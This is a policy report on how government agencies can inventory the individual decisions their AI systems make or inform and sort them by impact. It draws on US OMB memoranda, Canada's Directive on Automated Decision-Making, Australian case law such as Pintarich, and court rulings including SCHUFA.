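# Decision Inventories and Impact Classification for Government AI

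## What a decision inventory is and which rules call for one

A decision inventory is a government agency's list of the individual decisions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes, recommends or informs. The agency gives each decision an impact class based on how it can affect people. The class, the sensitivity of the data and the limits in the law together determine what the AI may do alone and where an official has to step in. Many governments already publish lists of the AI they use, but those lists have one entry for each use, and a single use can feed decisions with very different impacts.

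Take an imaginary office that pays a winter heating allowance. It has bought one AI tool, which reads everything that claimants send in. The tool passes each letter to a team, puts a claim on hold when a document seems to be missing, and recommends which claims to refuse. On a list of the office's software this is one line. As a list of decisions it looks like this:

| Decision | What a mistake does | Impact class |
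|---|---|---|
| Which team gets a letter | The wrong team sends it on the same day. The office stamps the date of receipt before the tool reads anything, so the claimant misses no deadline. | Routine |
| Whether to hold a claim for a missing document | The claimant hunts for papers the office already has, and the claim waits. A clerk's ordinary check puts it right before any payment falls due. | Significant |
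| Whether to refuse the allowance | A household goes without heating money that the law entitles it to. | High-impact |

A routine decision has no effect on rights, benefits or safety, and its errors are small, soon noticed and fully reversible. A significant decision has a material effect on someone, but ordinary review can fully correct it. A high-impact decision has a legal, binding or otherwise serious effect on rights, safety or access to essential services. A decision's class can depend heavily on circumstances, as the middle row shows. A week's hold in July inconveniences a claimant, but the same hold in December, when a payment is due, may leave a household in the cold, which back payment cannot undo.

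For each decision the office then writes an operational envelope, which sets the limits within which the AI may act. It covers the permitted actions, data and amounts, the approvals the AI needs, and the conditions under which it must stop. The heating office might let the tool route letters until staff find that more than one in fifty has gone to the wrong desk. It might cap a hold at five working days, after which a clerk must review it. For refusals, the tool might only gather the papers and leave the decision to an official. These limits matter most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists unauthorized actions and unclear permissions among the main risks, and notes that an agent with broad access to government systems may take actions its user never intended.

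### Decisions and uses of AI

Business consultants also use the phrase "decision inventory". In *The Decision Inventory*, Proctor describes a catalogue of the decisions behind a business process, which a firm draws up before it chooses any technology. The catalogue lists the owner of each decision, the information it needs and the limits of authority. Proctor co-founded a consultancy, and the definition has no official standing. The government version in this report is narrower because it starts from the decisions that involve AI.

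Governments have regulated the use case inventory, a list (usually public) of an agency's uses of AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened some of the first city registers in 2020, and that a 2024 count found 69 active public algorithm repositories worldwide. According to the paper, each entry in the US federal inventory consists of an agency's answers to a questionnaire about one use, including its purpose, outputs, stage of development and impact classification.

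The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the President's executive office and sets management rules for federal agencies, writes the questionnaire. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's work, improve its decisions or benefit the public. A scenario can be broad or narrow. The Department of Justice reported one commercial product, Thomson Reuters CLEAR, as two use cases because two of its bureaus use it. A use case inventory is therefore different from a list of products. It is also different from a list of decisions, because the 2025 form has a field for the system's outputs and a single question on whether the use is high-impact, but no field for the decisions those outputs feed into.

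If the heating office were federal, it would have trouble reporting this tool. OMB lists twenty everyday uses, including sorting incoming email, that an agency may report collectively. High-impact uses always need their own entries, and OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum now in force, presumes that decisions on requests for critical benefits are a high-impact use. If the office thinks of the tool as a mail sorter, it will report it with the everyday uses, and the inventory won't show the refusals. If it marks the whole tool as high-impact, it must sort mail under safeguards that OMB designed for much more serious matters. Two separate entries would solve both problems, but the office can write them only once it knows which decisions the tool affects.

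A recent dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows the same difficulty in a real agency. The SBA has been running a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic-relief loans, which it left out of its inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general believes the pilot is high-impact, while SBA managers said it did not qualify, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraudulent use of government services is high-impact, which favours the inspector general's view. But the presumption applies only where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that it carries enough weight in the outcome to count. It is unclear whether a flag meets that test, because it might lead to a telephone call or to a referral to a prosecutor. If the inventory had one entry for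 each decision that follows a flag, the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same decisions.

### The American rules since 2020

Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020 at the end of the first Trump administration, first required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI use cases. The order also directed them to set up governance processes and experiment with AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Two years later, Congress made the inventory a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act.

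OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, introduced sorting by impact in March 2024. Starting with that year's inventory, agencies had to mark two kinds of AI and describe the risks of each in more detail. Friedler and Selbst (2025) summarise the definitions in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. "Rights-impacting" AI had a significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities or access to resources and services. "Safety-impacting" AI had a significant effect on human life, the climate and environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Uses in either category had to meet minimum safeguards.

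On 3 April 2025, after the change of administration, OMB replaced M-24-10 with its current memorandum, M-25-21. OMB merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, which covers any AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, though OMB reminds agencies to manage risk in proportion to the risk expected.

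Friedler and Selbst read the two memoranda as covering largely the same AI, although the newer list of presumed categories drops election infrastructure and a wide range of education systems. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working at the White House.) Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, is more worried, arguing that M-25-21 leaves agencies to build their own compliance structures, that small or poor agencies will struggle to do so, and that protection will be uneven. The two readings are compatible, since Friedler and Selbst compare the texts and Langevin looks at the offices that have to apply them. Langevin's point matters more for classification, because two agencies can read the same definition and sort similar tools differently.

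M-25-21 requires every agency outside the Department of Defense and the intelligence community to inventory its AI uses at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains the inventory and sets up a process for deciding and documenting which uses are high-impact. The memorandum doesn't require a decision inventory, but whether a use is high-impact depends on the decisions that the AI's output feeds, and OMB tells agencies to evaluate that specific output when they apply the test. An official who doesn't know which decisions those are can't apply the test soundly, so a decision inventory helps agencies meet a requirement they already have.

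The memorandum appears to still be in force in December 2026. OMB's list of memoranda showed no successor as of 9 July 2026. Only one later title on the list mentions AI, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). That memorandum covers contracts for large language models and lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general was still assessing the agency against OMB's high-impact definition, and in November Das and colleagues treated the single category as the current rule.

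### Canada's four levels

Canada built the other main model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is mandatory for federal institutions and governs systems that assist or replace the judgment of a human decision maker. The directive has four impact levels. At the two highest, levels III and IV, humans must be involved at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. Amendments in 2023 extended the directive to internal services. They also require institutions, before launching a system, to publish the peer review findings and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the scored questionnaire that determines the system's impact level.

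A Canadian impact level reserves certain decisions for a person, which sets some of the limits on what the system may do in advance. The American high-impact label alone does not determine who decides, although M-25-21 requires agencies to provide human oversight suited to a high-impact use. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a use from the category, because OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

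### What a middle class adds

The three classes in the heating office's table are a working tool that an agency can adopt for its own purposes. They belong to neither system and have no legal force. OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices, so long as these are consistent with the memorandum. Langevin reports that the Department of Labor, for example, has a framework that assigns a risk category to each use. The assessment itself does not appear to be public.

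The held claim shows why a third class is useful. Under a yes-or-no test, the office has to class the hold with either the refusals or the mail. If it is classed with the refusals, the office must complete an impact assessment and get an independent review, and an office with dozens of such decisions will soon look for reasons to answer no. If it is classed with the mail, no special check applies. Suppose the office takes 20,000 claims a year and the tool wrongly holds one in twenty. 1,000 people would then have to look for papers they have already supplied. A middle class lets the office require a proportionate check, such as having a clerk review a sample of held claims each week. It also identifies the decisions most likely to become more serious, so the office knows to reconsider the hold before winter.

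A middle class lets a reluctant manager avoid putting a decision in the higher class where it belongs, which a yes-or-no test would prevent. Calling the middle class "significant" adds to the problem, because under M-25-21 a "material" or "significant" effect on rights or safety is already enough for high-impact status, even if ordinary review can correct the effect. The held claim, which is in the middle class of the office's table, could well count as high-impact under the federal rule if the tool's output is the main reason for the hold.

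A high-impact decision can also involve a tool that is not high-impact AI. Refusing the allowance is a high-impact decision whoever makes it, but a tool that only fetches the claimant's file for the official is unlikely to be a principal basis for the refusal, so it is probably not high-impact AI. A federal agency that uses the three classes should therefore also answer OMB's question for every decision and record the answer in a separate column. Where the answer is yes, the federal minimum practices apply, whatever class the agency gave the decision.

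## Finding the decisions and writing an entry for each

An agency rarely starts with a list of its decisions. Staff at the imaginary heating office know about refusals because claimants complain about them, but they may never have noticed that software also determines which claims a clerk opens first. The office has to compile its list from several kinds of record, each of which is incomplete.

An inventory starts with statutes, because an agency can refuse a benefit or impose a fine only if a law gives it the power. Reading them identifies most of the formal decisions before anyone examines the computer systems. Delegations of authority, the documents in which an agency's head gives powers to particular posts, then show which official is responsible for each decision. In Australia, statutes can also show where decisions are automated. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts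 the federal government's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

The law shows what an agency may automate, though it often shows little about what the agency has automated. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) regulates privacy and freedom of information. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* quotes a provision that allows computer programs to make any decision an officer could make under social security law. To find out what happens in practice, the heating office checks its process maps, the diagrams of who does what to a claim and in what order. It collects every letter, text message and online status it sends the public, since each one that announces an outcome should reflect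 a decision. Appeal and complaint records add decisions whose effects people felt, whatever the office called them. System logs record what the software did, including actions that nobody told the claimant or the clerk about.

The office then sets the lists side by side and looks into every decision that some of them lack. The comparison might come out like this:

| Decision | Statutes and delegations | Process map | Notices | Appeals | System logs |
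|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the allowance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold a claim for a missing document | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Close a held claim after 28 days without a reply | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choose which claim a clerk opens next | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Waive an overpayment in a case of hardship | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The closure came to light because a few claimants rang about a missing payment and then appealed. The law does not mention it, the process map ends at the hold, and the office sends no letter about it. The waiver, by contrast, is provided for in law, but the office has no trace of anyone granting or refusing one. Perhaps nobody has ever asked for one. Or software may be sending debt letters with no step at which hardship could be raised, in which case the office is refusing every waiver without knowing it.

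The OAIC made a comparison of this kind from outside the agencies in October 2025. It found 64 statutes that allow automated decisions, identified 23 agencies with that authority, and searched their websites and publication plans for mention of it. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. For the other 19, the OAIC looked for outside evidence such as press articles and independent reviews. This evidence suggested that two were probably automating decisions, but the OAIC found nothing about the remaining 17. It did not ask the agencies, so the 17 may include some that have never used the power. An agency that compares its own lists can ask the staff concerned.

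Asking staff also catches tools that leave no record. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) gives the example of an employer that lets employees use an AI chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions. A tool like that may not appear on any process map or in the agency's logs.

### Drawing what a decision depends on

A process map shows the order of the steps but usually little about how anyone reaches a conclusion at each step. The Decision Model and Notation (DMN) standard is used to describe how those conclusions are reached. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, adopted the first version in 2015, and OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) is version 1.5. OMG designed DMN for use alongside the standard notation for process maps, so a box marked "check claim" on the map can have its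 own diagram showing how that decision is made.

FICO's *Book Excerpt* lists the four kinds of element in such a drawing: decisions, input data, business knowledge models and knowledge sources. Business Process Incubator's *Introduction to OMG’s new standard DMN 1.0* defines a decision as "the act of determining an output" from input values. Input data are the facts that go in, and a business knowledge model holds reusable know-how such as a formula. A knowledge source is the authority behind a decision. According to IBM Community (2023), it can be a regulation, a policy, training material or an expert's advice. A decision that feeds into another is a sub-decision.

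For the heating allowance, a small drawing would come out in words like this:

- Decision: grant or refuse the allowance
  - Knowledge source: the section of the Act that creates the allowance
  - Sub-decision: is the household's income under the limit?
    - Input data: wage slips and benefit records
    - Business knowledge model: the formula that turns wage slips into a yearly income
    - Knowledge source: the regulation that sets the limit
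  - Sub-decision: is the proof of address good enough?
    - Input data: the document that the claimant sent
    - Knowledge source: the office's own guidance on acceptable documents

Suppose the AI tool judges the proof of address. This judgment is part of a harmless-looking step on the process map, but in the drawing a line runs directly from it to the refusal. The drawing also shows that no law defines good proof. The tool is applying the office's own guidance, which the office can change and a tribunal may reject.

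IBM Community warns modellers not to treat all the data a system passes along as a requirement of the decision, because the extra data may be left over from an old design. The address question requires one document, but if the tool is a learned model that receives the whole file, a clerk can't easily tell which parts affected the answer. The entry should therefore record what the decision needs and, separately, what the system receives.

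### What counts as a decision

DMN does not settle which decisions belong in the inventory, because under its definition working out someone's age from a date of birth is a decision too. Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* offers a narrower test. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system is in scope if it makes or supports such a decision at any point in the process, even when an officer makes the final decision. The guide has a list of examples on each side of the line, and pairing them makes the line easier to see:

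| Activity | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications | By complexity, using criteria that the machine has defined | By age or province, where legislation sets the rule and it takes no judgement to apply |
| Reviewing applications | Recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit | Checking that the applicant has filled in every mandatory field |
| Summarising | Client information, for an officer who determines eligibility | An unclassified news article, for colleagues |
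| Answering questions | A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Calculating | The probability that a transaction is fraudulent | A cost, from published prices and formulas |

Summaries belong in the inventory even though they recommend nothing, because an officer who reads only the summary cannot weigh what it left out. How strongly an output influences the officer is a separate question, and the inventory should have an entry even where that influence is small.

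Australia's scope is narrower. From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies under the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. An OAIC consultation paper uses a spreadsheet as an example. A formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline is covered if the score is a key factor in who gets attention first, but one that only converts a date of birth into an age is not. An agency applying the duty should use the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), which followed the consultation paper in September.

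Doing nothing can also be a decision. The Australian duty expressly includes refusing or failing to make one, but the OAIC left open whether a woman is subject to a decision when a website's algorithm never shows her a job advertisement. OMB's M-25-21 comes close to answering that question. Its account of AI risks applies whether or not anyone can readily tell that a decision was made, and it mentions a system that "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action".

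Background tasks are a reason to use the Canadian list with caution, because it puts email spam filters out of scope. That is sensible for most office mail, but if a filter discards a wage slip sent to the address for claimants' evidence, the claim can be put on hold and then closed. The heating office would do better to follow the claim than to go by the type of tool. It can make an entry wherever a system's output changes what happens to someone's case, including when the output causes the case to stall.

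### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered when a computer's output can count as a decision if no official intended to make one. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive all the interest. An officer agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax while the office considered the request, and typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, sent in December 2014 without the officer reading it, accepted a lump sum of $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Accountants Daily reports that the system did not let him change the wording or the interest calculation.

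Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant what Pintarich took it to mean, but two held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces this test to an earlier immigration case. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that people might find the result unfair and might doubt whether they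 could rely on official letters, but thought the situation would seldom arise.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", as departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by claiming that its officer had meant something different from what its system sent. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials and automated systems came to depend on each other more.

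The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's view stands. It is unclear how widely the majority's test applies. The majority called it a general statement that may not fit every issue, and some statutes already provide that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is now responsible for developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

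Kerr's test is better for an inventory. The majority was answering a narrower question, whether the tax office had exercised a particular legal power. An agency using the majority's test would leave out every output that no official had thought about, which are the outputs it most needs to find. Kerr's test brings in some letters that are merely ambiguous, but an extra entry is far less trouble for an agency than a dispute like this one. The officer testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around", which is a good reason to read the templates when collecting notices.

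The judges also discussed a case in which two organisations had each asked a shire in Western Australia for a permit to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The shire granted one permit, and the court in that case held that it had therefore refused the other, even without considering the refusal. This reasoning matters for any system that ranks people for something scarce. If a tool picks 200 of 900 applications for this winter's home insulation grants, the agency has also refused the other 700, and the entry should include those refusals.

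### Systems that follow written rules

The letter system in *Pintarich* would almost certainly fall outside the American rules, because it followed a template that people had written. OMB excludes robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a person's routine clicks and keystrokes, and any other system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", however many rules it has. OMB also says that no system is too simple to count as AI, so even a statistical model with five variables is covered.

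Canada's directive covers both kinds if they replace or assist judgement. The Government of Canada excludes systems that only calculate or that apply a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18 set by regulation.

There is a reasonable case for the American choice to leave rule-based systems out of the inventory. Nobody wrote down how a learned model will treat the next claim, so it needs kinds of testing that readable rules may not. Rule-based systems remain subject to OMB's general policies on information systems. Including every benefit calculator would also make the inventory much longer and the entries that deserve attention harder to find.

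One argument for Canada's choice is that claimants lose the same money whichever kind of program refuses the claim. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting written rules can be too complex for a person to follow, and that even a clear rule can discriminate when applied to real data. Their example is a rule that declines a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who took maternity leave. Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government uses fairly simple rules, according to a consultation by the Attorney-General's Department that the OAIC quotes. A list limited to machine learning would miss most of it, and would have missed Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme that relied on averaged incomes.

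Canada's test takes more work to apply, because someone has to decide whether a rule replaces judgement. Calculations are especially easy to misjudge. If the heating office multiplies one month's wages by twelve, the arithmetic is simple, but choosing a single month is a judgement about what the household earns. The directive also exempts systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 unless the department has significantly modified them, so an old rule engine can run for years without an assessment. An agency has no reason to copy that exemption into its own inventory.

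On balance, the Canadian scope is better for an internal list. An agency can list both kinds of system, note which kind each one is, and filter the list when it reports to OMB. The note also helps with mixed systems. M-25-21 applies to any functionality that "implements or is reliant on AI". Under a written rule, the heating office's held claims are closed after 28 days, counted from when the AI tool places the hold. There is therefore a good case that M-25-21 covers the closure, but an office that listed only its machine-learning tools would probably never have considered the question.

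### How finely to divide

These rules don't define how much a single decision covers, so "process a claim" could be one entry or fifty. Rystrøm and colleagues face the same problem in sorting AI systems, and they separate two systems only where the technical difference affects public values such as accountability or equal treatment. An agency can treat decisions the same way. It should split an entry when the parts differ in legal source, what the AI does, the consequences of a mistake or how someone can appeal, and otherwise leave it whole.

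Entries that are too broad hide errors. Suppose the heating office refuses 4,000 claims a year, 3,000 because they arrived late and 1,000 because the household's income is too high. Lateness is easy to establish, and only 15 of those refusals (0.5%) are wrong. Income is harder to establish, and 80 of those refusals (8%) are wrong. A single entry for all refusals would show 95 errors in 4,000, or about 2.4%. If the office investigates only decisions with an error rate above 5%, it will miss the income refusals, even though 80 households a year are denied money they are owed.

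Dividing decisions too finely takes more staff time. If an entry takes three hours to write and one hour a year to check, 40 entries take 120 hours to write and 40 hours a year to check, while 400 entries take 1,200 and 400. Staff with that many entries to write will start copying from one to the next. Very small entries can also make a serious outcome look harmless. Putting a claim at the back of the queue, holding it and closing it may each seem minor, but together they mean the household loses its allowance. Each entry should therefore name the decision it feeds into, the link that a line shows in a DMN diagram.

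The judges in *Pintarich* disagreed about where one decision ended and another began. The majority treated the payment arrangement and the waiver of interest as separate matters, each needing its own conclusion. Kerr thought the two were intertwined, since the arrangement arose out of the request for a waiver. An inventory should follow the majority on this point, because more time to pay and a waiver of $335,000 are very different concessions. An official who had to list both against the same letter template might also have noticed that its wording granted both.

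### The entry

The template below has ten fields and uses the closure of held claims as its example. Staff should write "none found" when they cannot fill a field, rather than guess, because a recorded gap is as useful as an answer.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The choice, worded so that it has at least two outcomes, and any later decision it feeds | Close a held claim or keep it open when 28 days pass without a reply. Closing it has the same effect as refusing the allowance. |
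| Person affected | Everyone who bears the result, including people who did not apply | The claimant and the rest of the household |
| Legal source | The section, regulation or guidance that permits the decision | None found. The Act allows the office to refuse a claim but does not mention closing one. |
| Accountable official | The post that holds the delegated power | The head of claims, who holds the power to refuse |
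| AI output | What the system produces, and whether it learned its behaviour or follows written rules | A learned model places the hold, which starts the clock. A written rule closes the claim. |
| Human step | What a person does, when, and with what information | A clerk confirms in the first week that the document is missing. Nobody looks at the claim again before it closes. |
| Yearly volume | A count from the logs, with the total it comes from | 400 closures out of 20,000 claims |
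| Data | What the decision needs and what the system receives | It needs the date of the hold and the date of any reply. The AI tool receives the whole claim file. |
| Reversibility | How fast the office can undo a mistake, and what it cannot restore | A clerk can reopen a claim within a day and pay the arrears. The household has still gone without heating in the meantime. |
| Appeal route | Who hears a challenge, by what deadline, and how the person learns of the decision | A tribunal hears appeals against refusals within one month. The office sends no notice of a closure, so a claimant may miss the deadline. |

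## Judging how far the AI's output determines a decision

The entry for a decision records what the AI produces and what a person does next. The agency must also judge how much the output influences the result, which can differ between two offices even if they buy the same tool and have an official sign every refusal. The official in one office may read the claim and only glance at the recommendation, while the official in the other does the reverse.

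### The principal-basis test

Under US federal rules, an AI counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a serious decision. OMB does not define the phrase. A tool that only fetches a claimant's file probably doesn't qualify, even if the file leads to a refusal. Human oversight alone does not exempt a use, because an agency could then exempt any tool by having an official sign off on its output. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, calls a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

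The wording is also "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an output can presumably qualify even when the official has other grounds.

If a use belongs to a presumed category and the agency thinks it does not meet the test, an official must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its justification.

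Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB takes a much wider view of risk. It includes risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision as well as AI that fully automates one, whether or not the people involved know how far the AI influenced them. The two passages are compatible, because this one describes where harm can come from and the narrower one determines which uses need testing, impact assessments and monitoring. Together, though, they leave some tools that OMB recognises as risky outside the minimum practices. The wider passage also suggests that asking officials how much they rely on a tool is not enough, since they may not know.

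### Hiring and the OPM memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the test to its own field in August 2026. Its chief information officer, Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, explained that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) lists four uses that it considers generally not high-impact, each with conditions:

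| Use | Generally not high-impact if | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés and summarising candidates | An official reviews the whole application and justifies the result from it | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the application |
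| Checking the file before a final job offer | The AI only points out missing papers or errors for staff to follow up | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analysing completed hiring | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis | The agency reuses the analysis for a decision about an individual, which needs its own assessment |

In OPM's view, even AI that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the high-impact category if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers. If nobody can check how the AI reached the score, the use is probably high-impact even when an official certifies the result. OPM consulted OMB on these views, but they are not OMB's determinations, and each agency remains responsible for making its own.

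OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the record, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official, rather than the AI's output, has supplied the decision's justification. It does not argue that a human reviewer exempts a tool. It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should look for whatever in fact justifies the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still fall outside the category. His most striking example was the second row of the table, since summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

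OPM focuses on what justifies a decision and Anex-Ries on what influences it, which can be different things. Suppose an AI summary leaves out a candidate's most relevant job. The official opens the application expecting a weak candidate, finds some weaknesses, and writes a refusal that cites only the application. The reasons are adequate on paper, but the summary may still have changed the result. OPM tries to address this by requiring that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents. A note in the file cannot show what would have happened without the AI. An agency could test this by comparing decisions made with and without the tool, but OPM's conditions do not require it.

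The conditions also conflict with the aim of saving time. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and each application takes ten minutes to read, or about 67 hours in total. Reading 400 one-minute summaries and then 30 full applications takes about 12 hours, but the official sees only a summary of the other 370. By OPM's standard, that use is high-impact. A tool that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, as in Starr's example, could still save some time within the conditions, though probably much less.

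### Extracting data about separated families

Extracting facts from a document seems further from a decision than screening candidates does. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relied on this reasoning when it reclassified ACF Horizons, a tool used by its Administration for Children and Families (ACF). When border officials separate a child from a parent or guardian, a legal settlement requires them to send certain details about the adult to ACF's refugee office. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that these details arrive as a block of free text and are sometimes incomplete.

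HHS's 2024 inventory entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, says the tool uses commercial language models to sort the text into fields and highlight whether the required fields are present. Staff do a final review and go back to the border agency when something appears to be missing. HHS classed the tool as safety-impacting that year. In the 2025 inventory, it listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, saying that it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its outputs were not a principal basis for a decision. The new federal memorandum does not obviously explain the change, because both administrations' definitions depended on whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision.

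HHS has a reasonable case for its classification. The tool makes no recommendations, staff review its work, and in another version of the 2024 entry HHS said it planned to add the information to each child's profile "for reference". But Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the margin for error is extremely low when children have been separated from their parents, and that HHS's published justification was only two sentences long. FedScoop found it unclear whether HHS was misclassifying its tools, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

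The 2024 entry identifies one decision that the output feeds, whether to ask the border agency for more information. Suppose a notice lacks a mother's telephone number, and the tool puts a detention centre's number in that field and marks it complete. Staff will catch the mistake if they compare every field with the original notice, but if they look only at fields marked as missing, nobody will ask for the mother's number and the output will have determined the decision. The published descriptions do not show which way staff work, so an outsider can't tell whether the new class is right.

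A related ACF tool handles notices about the safety of children who have left the office's care. In 2024, HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions* stated that the AI would recommend which notices staff should review first "but not make decisions". That ranking may make a child's notice wait longer, so the order of review belongs in a decision inventory. HHS's 2025 entry for a very similar tool does not mention ranking, and HHS again determined that the use was not high-impact. That determination is easier to defend if the tool no longer ranks notices than if HHS only dropped the ranking from its description.

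### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument and lost. It gives banks and other clients a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

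In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with poor scores a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have to explain the score to the loan applicant, OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

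According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the judgment covers any automated output that plays a determining role, even if it is not the only factor. But the ruling does not make every score a decision. The court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

OPM's approach starts with the official's reasons, while the European approach looks at what people do with a score they receive. The European approach is harder to satisfy with paperwork. To follow it for Horizons, HHS would need to know how often staff questioned notices that the tool had marked complete. The ruling is less certain to apply to a tool that an agency runs for its own officials, because the court's argument about the gap concerned a case with three parties: the person, the scoring company and the lender.

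### How often people follow algorithmic advice

People can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for pretrial release decisions, 70% of the time. But according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of the same tool found that giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions. Both results can be true if the judges would mostly have made the same decisions without the tool.

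Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the chance of admission. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. They then chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even where the models disagreed substantially.

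This is good evidence that officials do not simply follow a score. The officers were trained, they had the essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off. But every application carried a score, so the experiment could not measure the effect of having a score compared with having none.

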